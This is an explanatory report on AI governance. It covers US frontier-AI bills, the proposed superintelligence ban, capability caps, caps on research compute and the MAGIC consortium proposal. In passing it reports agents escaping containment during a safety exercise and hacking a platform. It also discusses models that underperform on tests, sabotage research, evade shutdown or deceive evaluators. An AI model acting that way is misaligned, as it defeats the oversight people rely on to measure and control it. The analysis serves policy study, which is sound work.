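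S.2938 sets no standard that models must pass and gives the government no power to refuse their release, so it is not a licensing bill. A developer could take part, receive an official report that its model helps terrorists build weapons, and still release it. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company, so internal use needs no clearance either. The sponsors aim to collect evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the recommendation must cover licensing. The programme would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, potentially including nationalisation. The Secretary could propose a replacement for the 10²⁶ threshold, but only Congress could put it into effect.

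*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newer bills, which go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | S.2938 | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Hawley, Blumenthal | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who is covered | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
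| What a developer needs | To take part in testing before release | To meet government safety standards, with tests before internal use and before release | Approval before release | No licence, and no binding federal safety standard to meet |
| Who tests | Energy Department | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
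| Who can block | No one, once the developer takes part | Commerce Secretary | The government, through a new Commerce regulator | The government, through a new Commerce regulator |
| Status and timing | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment and ends after 7 years | Draft of 2 December 2026; emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Revision of a bill from July 2026 |

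Only MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is a licensing law in the full sense, and Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But they rate SAFE as the strongest. Its tests cover models that a company uses only internally, its standards are binding, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But if SAFE lets a model go ahead whenever the Secretary doesn't object, it resembles the drug law of 1938 more than that of 1962, and a model could go ahead because the Secretary was slow or timid.

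SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, do something no ordinary licence does: make companies specify and then keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on growth would fill a gap, because a regulator that licenses one model at a time might approve ten models, each only slightly riskier than the last, without getting to consider how quickly the risk was growing. Inputs such as compute would be much easier to limit than capabilities, which have no agreed unit.

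FRONTIER has changed the most. In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original bill as including audits, incident reports, duties that grew with the developer's size, and uniform national rules meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do SAFE and MONITOR. As recently as September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a blocking power with an override of state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan may have lost her Republican partner over the revision. Jay Obernolte co-led the original bill but hasn't formally joined the new one.

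Any testing body will have a heavy workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers worldwide will release 23 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, or about one every 16 days, and SAFE would also cover models that are never released. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warns that requiring approval before release will constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours SAFE's design over the other two, provided Congress funds it.

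The courts could also weaken a licensing law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act promptly and carry the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. If judges applied that rule to developers who publish their parameters, the burden of proof would shift back to the government, which would defeat much of the purpose of licensing.

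None of the four bills is likely to pass soon. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one, where Democrats will have the majority. Of the three newer bills, only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Even if SAFE became law on the first day of the next Congress, its main provisions would not start until mid-2028. If training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest runs will be about nine times the size of today's by then.

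## Capping what models can do or how fast they improve

Under a licensing law, a regulator decides case by case whether a model is too capable. Some legislators and researchers would rather set the limit in advance, either by banning models that reach a stated level of ability or by limiting how quickly models improve. Their main argument is that harm comes from what a model can do. A model that can design a pathogen is as dangerous if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as with 10²⁷, and a limit on ability doesn't go out of date when someone finds a way to train models with less compute. DeepSeek-R1, whose training compute is far below the thresholds in California and New York, would not be exempt from such a limit on that basis.

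### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. They introduced the full text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In his announcement, Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

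The bill would also impose a temporary pause based on training compute. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would immediately have to stop work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. In the long term, the bill would therefore require a licence for advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

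The EU uses the same number, 10²⁵, but only to trigger evaluation and reporting. It is a low threshold for a pause, because GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that much compute. Heron, the invented model from earlier, is just over it. The condition for ending the pause is also strange. The pause would continue indefinitely if Congress refused to fund the department's staff, so the bill's opponents could prolong it by blocking that funding.

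*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals, which it compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The government would also have to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

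The definition of superintelligence matters because violators could face prison, and it has changed. The summary of 3 September covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the text introduced three weeks later instead covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" but doesn't say how broadly. In remarks in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defines superintelligence as AI that humans can no longer control or turn off.

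GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for these definitions. OpenAI released it on the day of the announcement, and Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive work.

| Definition of superintelligence | Origin | Would GPT-6 Astra count? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Probably |
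| Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Text of 23 September, as Stan reports it | Arguable |
| Exceeds human cognitive ability | Cappelletti's report | Depends on which abilities |
| Beyond human ability to control or turn off | Casar's remarks | Probably not |
| Substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | No |

The first two answers depend on what "human" means. Astra is better than an average adult at programming, mathematics, translation and summarising legal documents, which is surely a broad range, but it would beat the best specialists in far fewer fields. The answers also depend on who chooses the domains. Examination subjects would favour the model, while jobs that require months of follow-through and a good deal of persuading colleagues would favour people.

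Under the summary's wording, a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to withdraw its newest product on the day it came out. The sponsors probably didn't intend this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Replacing "match" with "beat" helps, because a model that only equals people no longer counts. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and "most domains or tasks" could be challenged on that ground. The new department could publish a list of tests with pass marks, but it would then be setting the actual cap.

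The bill's alternative definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the feared harm directly, and no current model is likely to meet it, but nobody can safely test whether a model does. Evaluators can test a model's component skills, such as breaking into computers or evading shutdown, but must then guess whether it could combine them.

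This is presumably why the bill also covers what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar described this part of the bill as a ban, whereas Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. Heron's help with pathogens would clearly count as a precursor, and banning Heron for it would be reasonable. But any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, and a model that writes code for training its successor is arguably close to modifying its own functions. All three characteristics are sensible warning signs, but the last two would need much narrower definitions to justify a ban.

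Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the same risks seriously, praised the sponsors but wants "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January, as will the licensing bills.

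### Measuring ability well enough to limit it

The obvious tool for a ban on one dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, is an evaluation of that ability. A limit on general ability needs a broader measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks.

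An index of this kind places models and tests on one scale. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The index-maker looks for the values that best fit all the known results, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one point more capable should score 73%, and one three points more capable should score 95%. Beyond that, the test can barely distinguish a good model from a much better one, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. But the index can compare models that never took the same tests. Lifland and colleagues would include some private benchmarks to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

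Such an index is good for tracking progress but a poor basis for a ban. Its points have no fixed relation to harm, so there is no obvious score at which to set the cap. It also combines many abilities into one figure. Heron might have a mediocre overall score and still be one of the world's most dangerous models for biology. A model that excelled at mathematics and translation could exceed the cap without endangering anyone.

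A model must exist before anyone can test it, so if a capability cap forbids development, the developer discovers the violation only after committing it. By then, someone could steal the model's parameters. Testing unfinished versions during training and forecasting from smaller models would help, but neither is fully dependable because some abilities appear suddenly.

A model also scores higher when the tester gives it a web browser, a way to run code, more time to reason, or several attempts at each question. Later refinements can also raise its ability considerably, so a model well below a cap may exceed it within days without further pre-training. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the sponsors' summary is meant to address this, but it requires the regulator to predict what clever users will manage to do with a model, and the meaning of "easily" would change with every new tool.

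Finally, models that recognise a test and underperform are a bigger problem under a cap than under a reporting rule. A developer that gets a low score under the EU's rules has less paperwork, but under a cap the score determines whether a product that cost billions is legal. This gives the developer a strong reason not to search thoroughly for hidden abilities. Independent testers with full access to the model and its training records would reduce that temptation, but they could do little about a model that was itself hiding an ability well.

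Some AI companies have nevertheless set capability thresholds in voluntary safety policies. The industry has probably learned more about dangerous abilities from these policies than from any law. But each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them, and can revise the policy when it becomes inconvenient. Casar objects that relying on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

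On 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

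A threshold that counts expected capabilities can apply before a model exists, which is an advantage when the worry is about the next model. But it relies on a forecast by the company building the model instead of a measurement. Anthropic chose to disclose a forecast that might alarm people. A less forthcoming company with the same evidence could have forecast slightly less capable models and stayed under its threshold, and no outsider could have proved it wrong.

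### Pacing: a limit on speed

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI is improving. Some researchers consider this the more urgent problem because AI systems are starting to do AI research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, the result could be an intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden consider a version in which software improves but the number of chips doesn't grow. They estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. An agency that takes 18 months to write its first rules would be regulating models several generations old.

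In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not specify when to use them or how much to slow down. Some critics treated it as a call to stop. Dean Ball, a signatory and former White House adviser on AI, replied that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collects this and other reactions). This would be a slowdown relative to the progress that automated research is forecast to bring. If automated research were about to make progress ten times as fast, a rule that held it to three times today's speed would be a drastic restriction.

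A week after the letter, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, published four options for pacing American companies. They define pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives. The government could start with the easiest option and move to better ones as it became able to run them, though Lifland and colleagues would have it use either the second or the third, not both.

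The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Existing products would remain on sale, and the companies would keep their income. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap.

The second option sets minimum shares of a company's compute for serving customers and for safety research. For example, minimums of 70% and 25% would leave no more than 5% for making its models more capable. With limited exceptions, the company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used that share to improve its products would give its competitors the improvements. The government would track progress on a capability index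 and adjust the shares.

The third option limits which models companies may use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a model finished training in June 2026, its developer could sell it that summer but couldn't use it for AI research until March 2027. Each new model would then contribute to its successor later, which would weaken the feedback loop. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape the next model to share its goals. It uses a model's age in place of a test of ability.

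The fourth option is to cap the level of risk each company may pose, as estimated by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best regime if a government could run it well. A company could advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient. The disadvantage is that risk estimates are subjective, which leaves plenty of room for incompetence or political abuse. Their illustrative limit, less than 1% existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) per month, is also very high. At exactly 1% a month, the risk over a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If five companies each posed an independent risk of 1% a month, the combined risk would be about 45% a year. A government that adopted this option would surely want a much lower limit.

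The draft SAFE Act's limits on capability growth would give federal officials the authority to do some of this. Lifland and colleagues say the government could impose a basic version almost immediately, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

### Capping the compute that goes into research

The AI Futures Project has since concentrated on limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into improving its models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only large training runs would leave researchers free to keep finding better methods in small experiments. Those discoveries would accumulate unused, rivals could steal them in the meantime, and capability would jump when the next large run went ahead. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* similarly rejects six-month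 pauses on training and moratoriums on data centres in favour of a hard cap on internal research compute.

Nobody can enforce such a cap without knowing what each company does with its chips. Lifland would therefore begin with regular disclosures that an independent auditor checks. He argues that almost any form of pacing, including an age limit on the models that do research, needs these disclosures because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that no one was monitoring.

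*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this would work. A company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or program responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, so that an hour on a newer chip counts for more. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company would publish the totals. The table shows the paper's example of a company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities.

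| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The missing 1% or 2% in each column is computation done for customers and later used by the company for training. It also counts towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%.

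The hardest step is deciding which research falls under the cap. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that they can't define this precisely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, shows the difficulty. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it turned out to be a large part of what made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Much valuable safety research would have to compete for space under the cap if the definition were strict, but a loose definition would tempt companies to relabel their capabilities research as safety research.

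Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. They propose disclosures every two weeks or so, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities share. At first, companies would include the disclosures in the safety plans they publish under California's SB 53. Later they would move to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports. With further auditing measures, Larsen and Dean think the error could stay at around 6% even under serious pressure. Executives could still lie, and employees could conspire without their knowledge. Tracking the chips is a separate problem, and is much harder across borders.

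### What a 15% cap would buy

Larsen and Dean's main proposal is a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate depends on how strongly the speed of AI research responds to compute, and related work shows roughly how such a number arises.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models progress in software with a standard equation from growth economics:

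growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty.

Improving AI software gets harder as the software gets better, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Research effort also rises, because better AI does more of the research. If effort grows faster than difficulty, progress accelerates. Cutting a company's research compute reduces effort at every stage, since the company can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. This model of progress assumes that the company never has to restart training from scratch, which would be especially slow with less compute, so it probably understates the effect of a cut.

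Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the AI Futures Project expects ten times as much compute to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. This amounts to assuming that speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5. Going from the 66% in Larsen and Dean's example to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, which would make the explosion take about 2.8 times as long (4.4^0.7 ≈ 2.8). The delay would be 1.8 times the explosion's original length, so a one-year delay requires an explosion that would otherwise have taken between six and seven months.

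On this reconstruction, the one-year figure depends heavily on how long the explosion would take without the cap. If it would take three months, the same cap would delay it by only about five and a half months, so the cap gives the least delay in the scenario that most alarms its supporters. Cheating could also shorten the delay. If the 6% error means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% might really be using 21%, which would cut the delay from a year to about eight months.

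The 0.7 is uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that progress requires large experiments, so even a huge number of AI systems doing research would soon run short of chips. If that is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely and a cap on research compute would be very effective. The cap would be weaker, and an explosion more likely, if clever AI can make progress with few experiments. Even then it would have some force, because Larsen and Dean also count the compute that runs the AI systems doing the research.

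A cap on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities research also restricts that research much less than it seems to, because the company's total compute keeps growing. If that total grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for the world, 15% of it a year from now would equal about 62% of all the compute the company has today. That is nearly as much as the example company uses for capabilities before any cap. Research would be slower than it would have been without the cap, but not much slower than it is now. This makes the policy easier for companies to accept, but it also makes a fixed share a weak limit over several years unless a regulator keeps lowering it.

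Forethought also objects to the AI Futures Project's longer-term Plan A, a US–China agreement that would pause software progress from around 2030 while the supply of chips kept growing. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute. If each tenfold increase in compute made an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that began when the agreement collapsed would run 25 times as fast, taking about two weeks instead of a year.

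The one-year plan has the same weakness in a much milder form. When the cap ended, the company could move its chips from customers back to research, and its research compute would jump about 4.4-fold. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and they want governments to use that year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

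## MAGIC: a global compute cap with one exempt laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed taking frontier AI development away from companies. Governments would ban all training runs above a worldwide compute cap, except those of a single international laboratory, the consortium. A cap on research compute, by contrast, would slow the frontier companies but leave them in charge of frontier models.

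The paper came out in October 2023, less than three weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, a London AI company, soon followed it with a set of policy recommendations, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), and a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits Akash Wasil as co-author of both.

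### Why testing might come too late

The argument for MAGIC starts from a complaint about audits. Some proposals of the time had companies train a model first and testers examine it afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a model could gain dangerous abilities quickly in the middle of training. Their reasoning continues in three steps:

1. Regulators must be able to watch training as it happens and abort it at the first sign of danger.
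2. Oversight that tight and constant requires all such work to take place in one centralised facility.
3. Supervising one facility achieves little if others carry on unsupervised, so governments must ban everyone else's advanced development at the same time.

*Taking control* adds reasons to distrust tests. In 2023 Anthropic had just published a policy that based its precautions on the results of dangerous-capability tests. Miotti objects that such policies treat a model as safe until someone shows otherwise, and that testers would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has. These policies also let a company drop its own rules if it decides a competitor is taking unacceptable risks.

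Later events have supported the worry about late testing. OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so the test itself led to the harm. The argument that close supervision requires a single facility is much weaker. Inspectors with the power to stop a run could sit in several companies' data centres, as the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors do at every working power station. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that governments control biological weapons without building any first. But the convention against those weapons exempts no laboratory, so the comparison supports a moratorium more than it supports giving one laboratory a monopoly.

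The monopoly mainly offers a way to keep some of the benefits of advanced AI without a race. Miotti argues in the TIME article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* that a laboratory with no competitors can put safety first and share only the results it has shown to be safe. A moratorium with no exempt laboratory would also end the race, but the world would go without more advanced AI while it lasted.

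### What the consortium would be like

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and they concede a weakness in each.

Under the cap, only MAGIC could carry out training runs above the limit. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above it, and would check each other's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new monitoring within a country, because almost all AI companies work with a cloud provider and the providers already track the size of training runs. Enforcement through cloud providers would miss a company like xAI, which trains on its own supercomputer, unless the rule also covered anyone training on their own chips.

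Their longer-term plan is to control the chips themselves. In 2023 most companies in the world could buy an H100 without anyone recording where it went. Members would set up a directory of chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could then assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model.

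Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Like CERN, MAGIC would pool money and scientists, but CERN has no legal monopoly. No law prevents others from building their own version of its Large Hadron Collider, but nobody else has wanted to pay for one.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute cap works only while compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. As methods improved, MAGIC would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually there might be too many small training runs to monitor.

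They also promise that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected. Most would be, but the cap would apply to narrow and general models alike. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the level at which they would set the cap. They suggest a "compute bank" for outside researchers who need more computation. Its operators would provide remote access to central machines and monitor how people used them.

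MAGIC's mandate would be to build advanced models as safely as possible, however long that took. Its researchers would begin by experimenting with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would first try to build a "provably safe" model that matched existing ones, then slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove that it was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

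Nobody could prove this about a frontier model in 2023, and that is still true, so MAGIC might never get past its first step. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs. One of their examples is "cognitive emulation", which Conjecture was itself pursuing and which tries to make a system predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. They also point out that humans are human-level systems that don't cause human extinction, which shows that such systems are possible but doesn't help anyone build one. They expect safer designs to lose to ordinary ones in open competition, which is another reason they want a monopoly.

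Safety research could also backfire. Suppose MAGIC found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model of the usual opaque kind. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to a large model and get something far more powerful. If the method cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by a little over twentyfold, any company could build a model that good without exceeding the cap. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

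The laboratory would be one of the most secure places on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the site. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison if they revealed secrets. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left, though no such projects would exist if the moratorium held. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, for its technical expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

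The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The example is awkward because one of the project's physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than one. As a fallback, they suggest a coordinated network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure and the laboratories might start to compete. They also quote the head of Anthropic saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. They take this as a reason to distrust today's models, but it is equally a reason to doubt that MAGIC's staff, working in a sealed facility, would know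 what their own models could do.

Finally, MAGIC would be collective. Powerful states such as the United States and China could found it with a small coalition, provided they promised early and credibly that every other country could join. Smaller countries would gain a share of the benefits and some say over a technology that a few foreign companies now control.

MAGIC would first share scientific discoveries. It would build narrow tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and use them to look for medical advances such as a cure for cancer. A discovery costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have it once the laboratory had checked that it was safe to release. After automating research in narrow fields, and only if its systems seemed safe enough, MAGIC would move on to general-purpose AI, which could do a large fraction of the world's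 paid work. Members would then have to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues say the division should be equitable but don't suggest a formula. The sharing plan is therefore more convincing for scientific discoveries than for general-purpose AI, where most of the money would be.

The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that openness conflicts with security. It would let many countries join the moratorium but admit few people to the most sensitive research. It would choose scientists by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, nationality. A country could therefore give up frontier AI without having any of its own scientists admitted to the laboratory.

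### Two thresholds with changing names

The three 2023 papers share a two-tier design, but the names and some of the rules differ.

| | MAGIC paper | *Taking control* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "Frontier Threshold", no figure | "Danger threshold", no figure | "Danger Threshold", 10²¹ FLOP |
| Rule above it | National monitoring, reporting and audits | Affirmative safety evidence, reviewed by a regulator that MAGIC has certified | Proof that the developer follows suitable regulations and safeguards |
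| Upper threshold | "Horizon Threshold", 10²⁴ FLOP | "Moratorium threshold", 10²⁴ FLOP | "Moratorium Threshold", 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Rule above it | Ban, except for MAGIC | Ban, except for MAGIC | Ban |
| Who adjusts the thresholds | MAGIC | MAGIC | Yearly conferences of members, and later an international agency |

The treaty's lower threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, is tiny. One H100 could reach it in a month, and the chip time would cost about $700 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Scholefield and colleagues compared the thresholds at which four proposed international agreements would begin to regulate, and this was the lowest by a factor of a hundred.

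The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was also low for its time. GPT-4, from March 2023, used about 21 times as much. Falcon-180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released for anyone to download that September, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, nearly four times the cap. Inflection-2, announced in November, used ten times the cap. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, was just under the cap at 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

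*Taking control* describes the cap as "around the size of ChatGPT", which at the time ran on GPT-3.5 or, for paying customers, GPT-4. Miotti gives several reasons for choosing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain around the 2020s, GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and prominent industry figures expected human-level AI within a few years. The vast majority of AI development used far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

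These are good reasons for caution in general, but only the last has much to do with the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP. Moravec was comparing processing speeds, measured in FLOP/s, which can't by themselves determine a limit on the total FLOP in a training run. The number is better understood as a practical compromise that would stop the largest models and affect almost no one else.

*Taking control* also describes the trade-off backwards. It says that a threshold that is too low could let someone build human-level AI outside MAGIC, and that one that is too high would delay safe work. But a lower compute cap prohibits more, so a cap that is too low is the one that would delay safe work. The paper presumably uses "low" to mean lax, but a legislator who took the sentence literally would adjust the cap in the wrong direction.

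### Safety evidence and an emergency shutdown

Between the two thresholds, *Taking control* would require companies to provide affirmative safety evidence before building or releasing a model. Miotti offers some examples of what a company might have to show:

- It understands how the model reaches its conclusions.
- It knows every fact the model knows, and can keep particular facts from it.
- It can prevent the model from ever producing certain content.
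- Getting around the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000.
- The model can't deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti would have governments require compelling evidence of this at a bare minimum.

Miotti admits that experts don't know how to provide affirmative evidence of safety, and that the list is only illustrative. The price of an attack is the easiest item to test, since a regulator could hire people to attempt one. Identifying every fact encoded in a useful language model is probably impossible.

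As under other licensing laws, a strict regulator would have to refuse the most capable models, so the real cap would be below 10²⁴ FLOP.

Miotti takes the idea of a fixed limit on risk from nuclear safety, but misstates the example. *Taking control* says a reactor must have less than a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks for nearby residents. The American regulator's actual goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to those residents' risk of dying from cancer. This goal assumes that every plant adds some risk, and limits how much. A limit on extinction risk would also have to allow some risk and cap it, and Miotti leaves MAGIC to choose the number.

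The other safeguard is an emergency shutdown system, or "kill switch". Officials would monitor frontier development, warn MAGIC and other authorities if the risk passed an acceptable level, and halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. The system would consist mostly of people and telephone lines. Developers would have to register all work above a certain compute threshold, and a small government team would have direct contact with their executives and the owners of the data centres.

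Every few months the team would hold a drill. In Miotti's example, officials pretend that someone has found a way to use ChatGPT for very dangerous cyberattacks, then contact OpenAI and have it withdraw the service for a few minutes. They would time how long this took and fix whatever had slowed them down.

Of the proposals in the 2023 papers, the power to withdraw a released model would be the easiest to adopt on its own. It doesn't depend on choosing the right cap, and a single country could start immediately. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed that a government can already do this when a company controls access to its model. It can't withdraw Falcon-180B, because people all over the world have copies.

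### From one country's cap to a treaty

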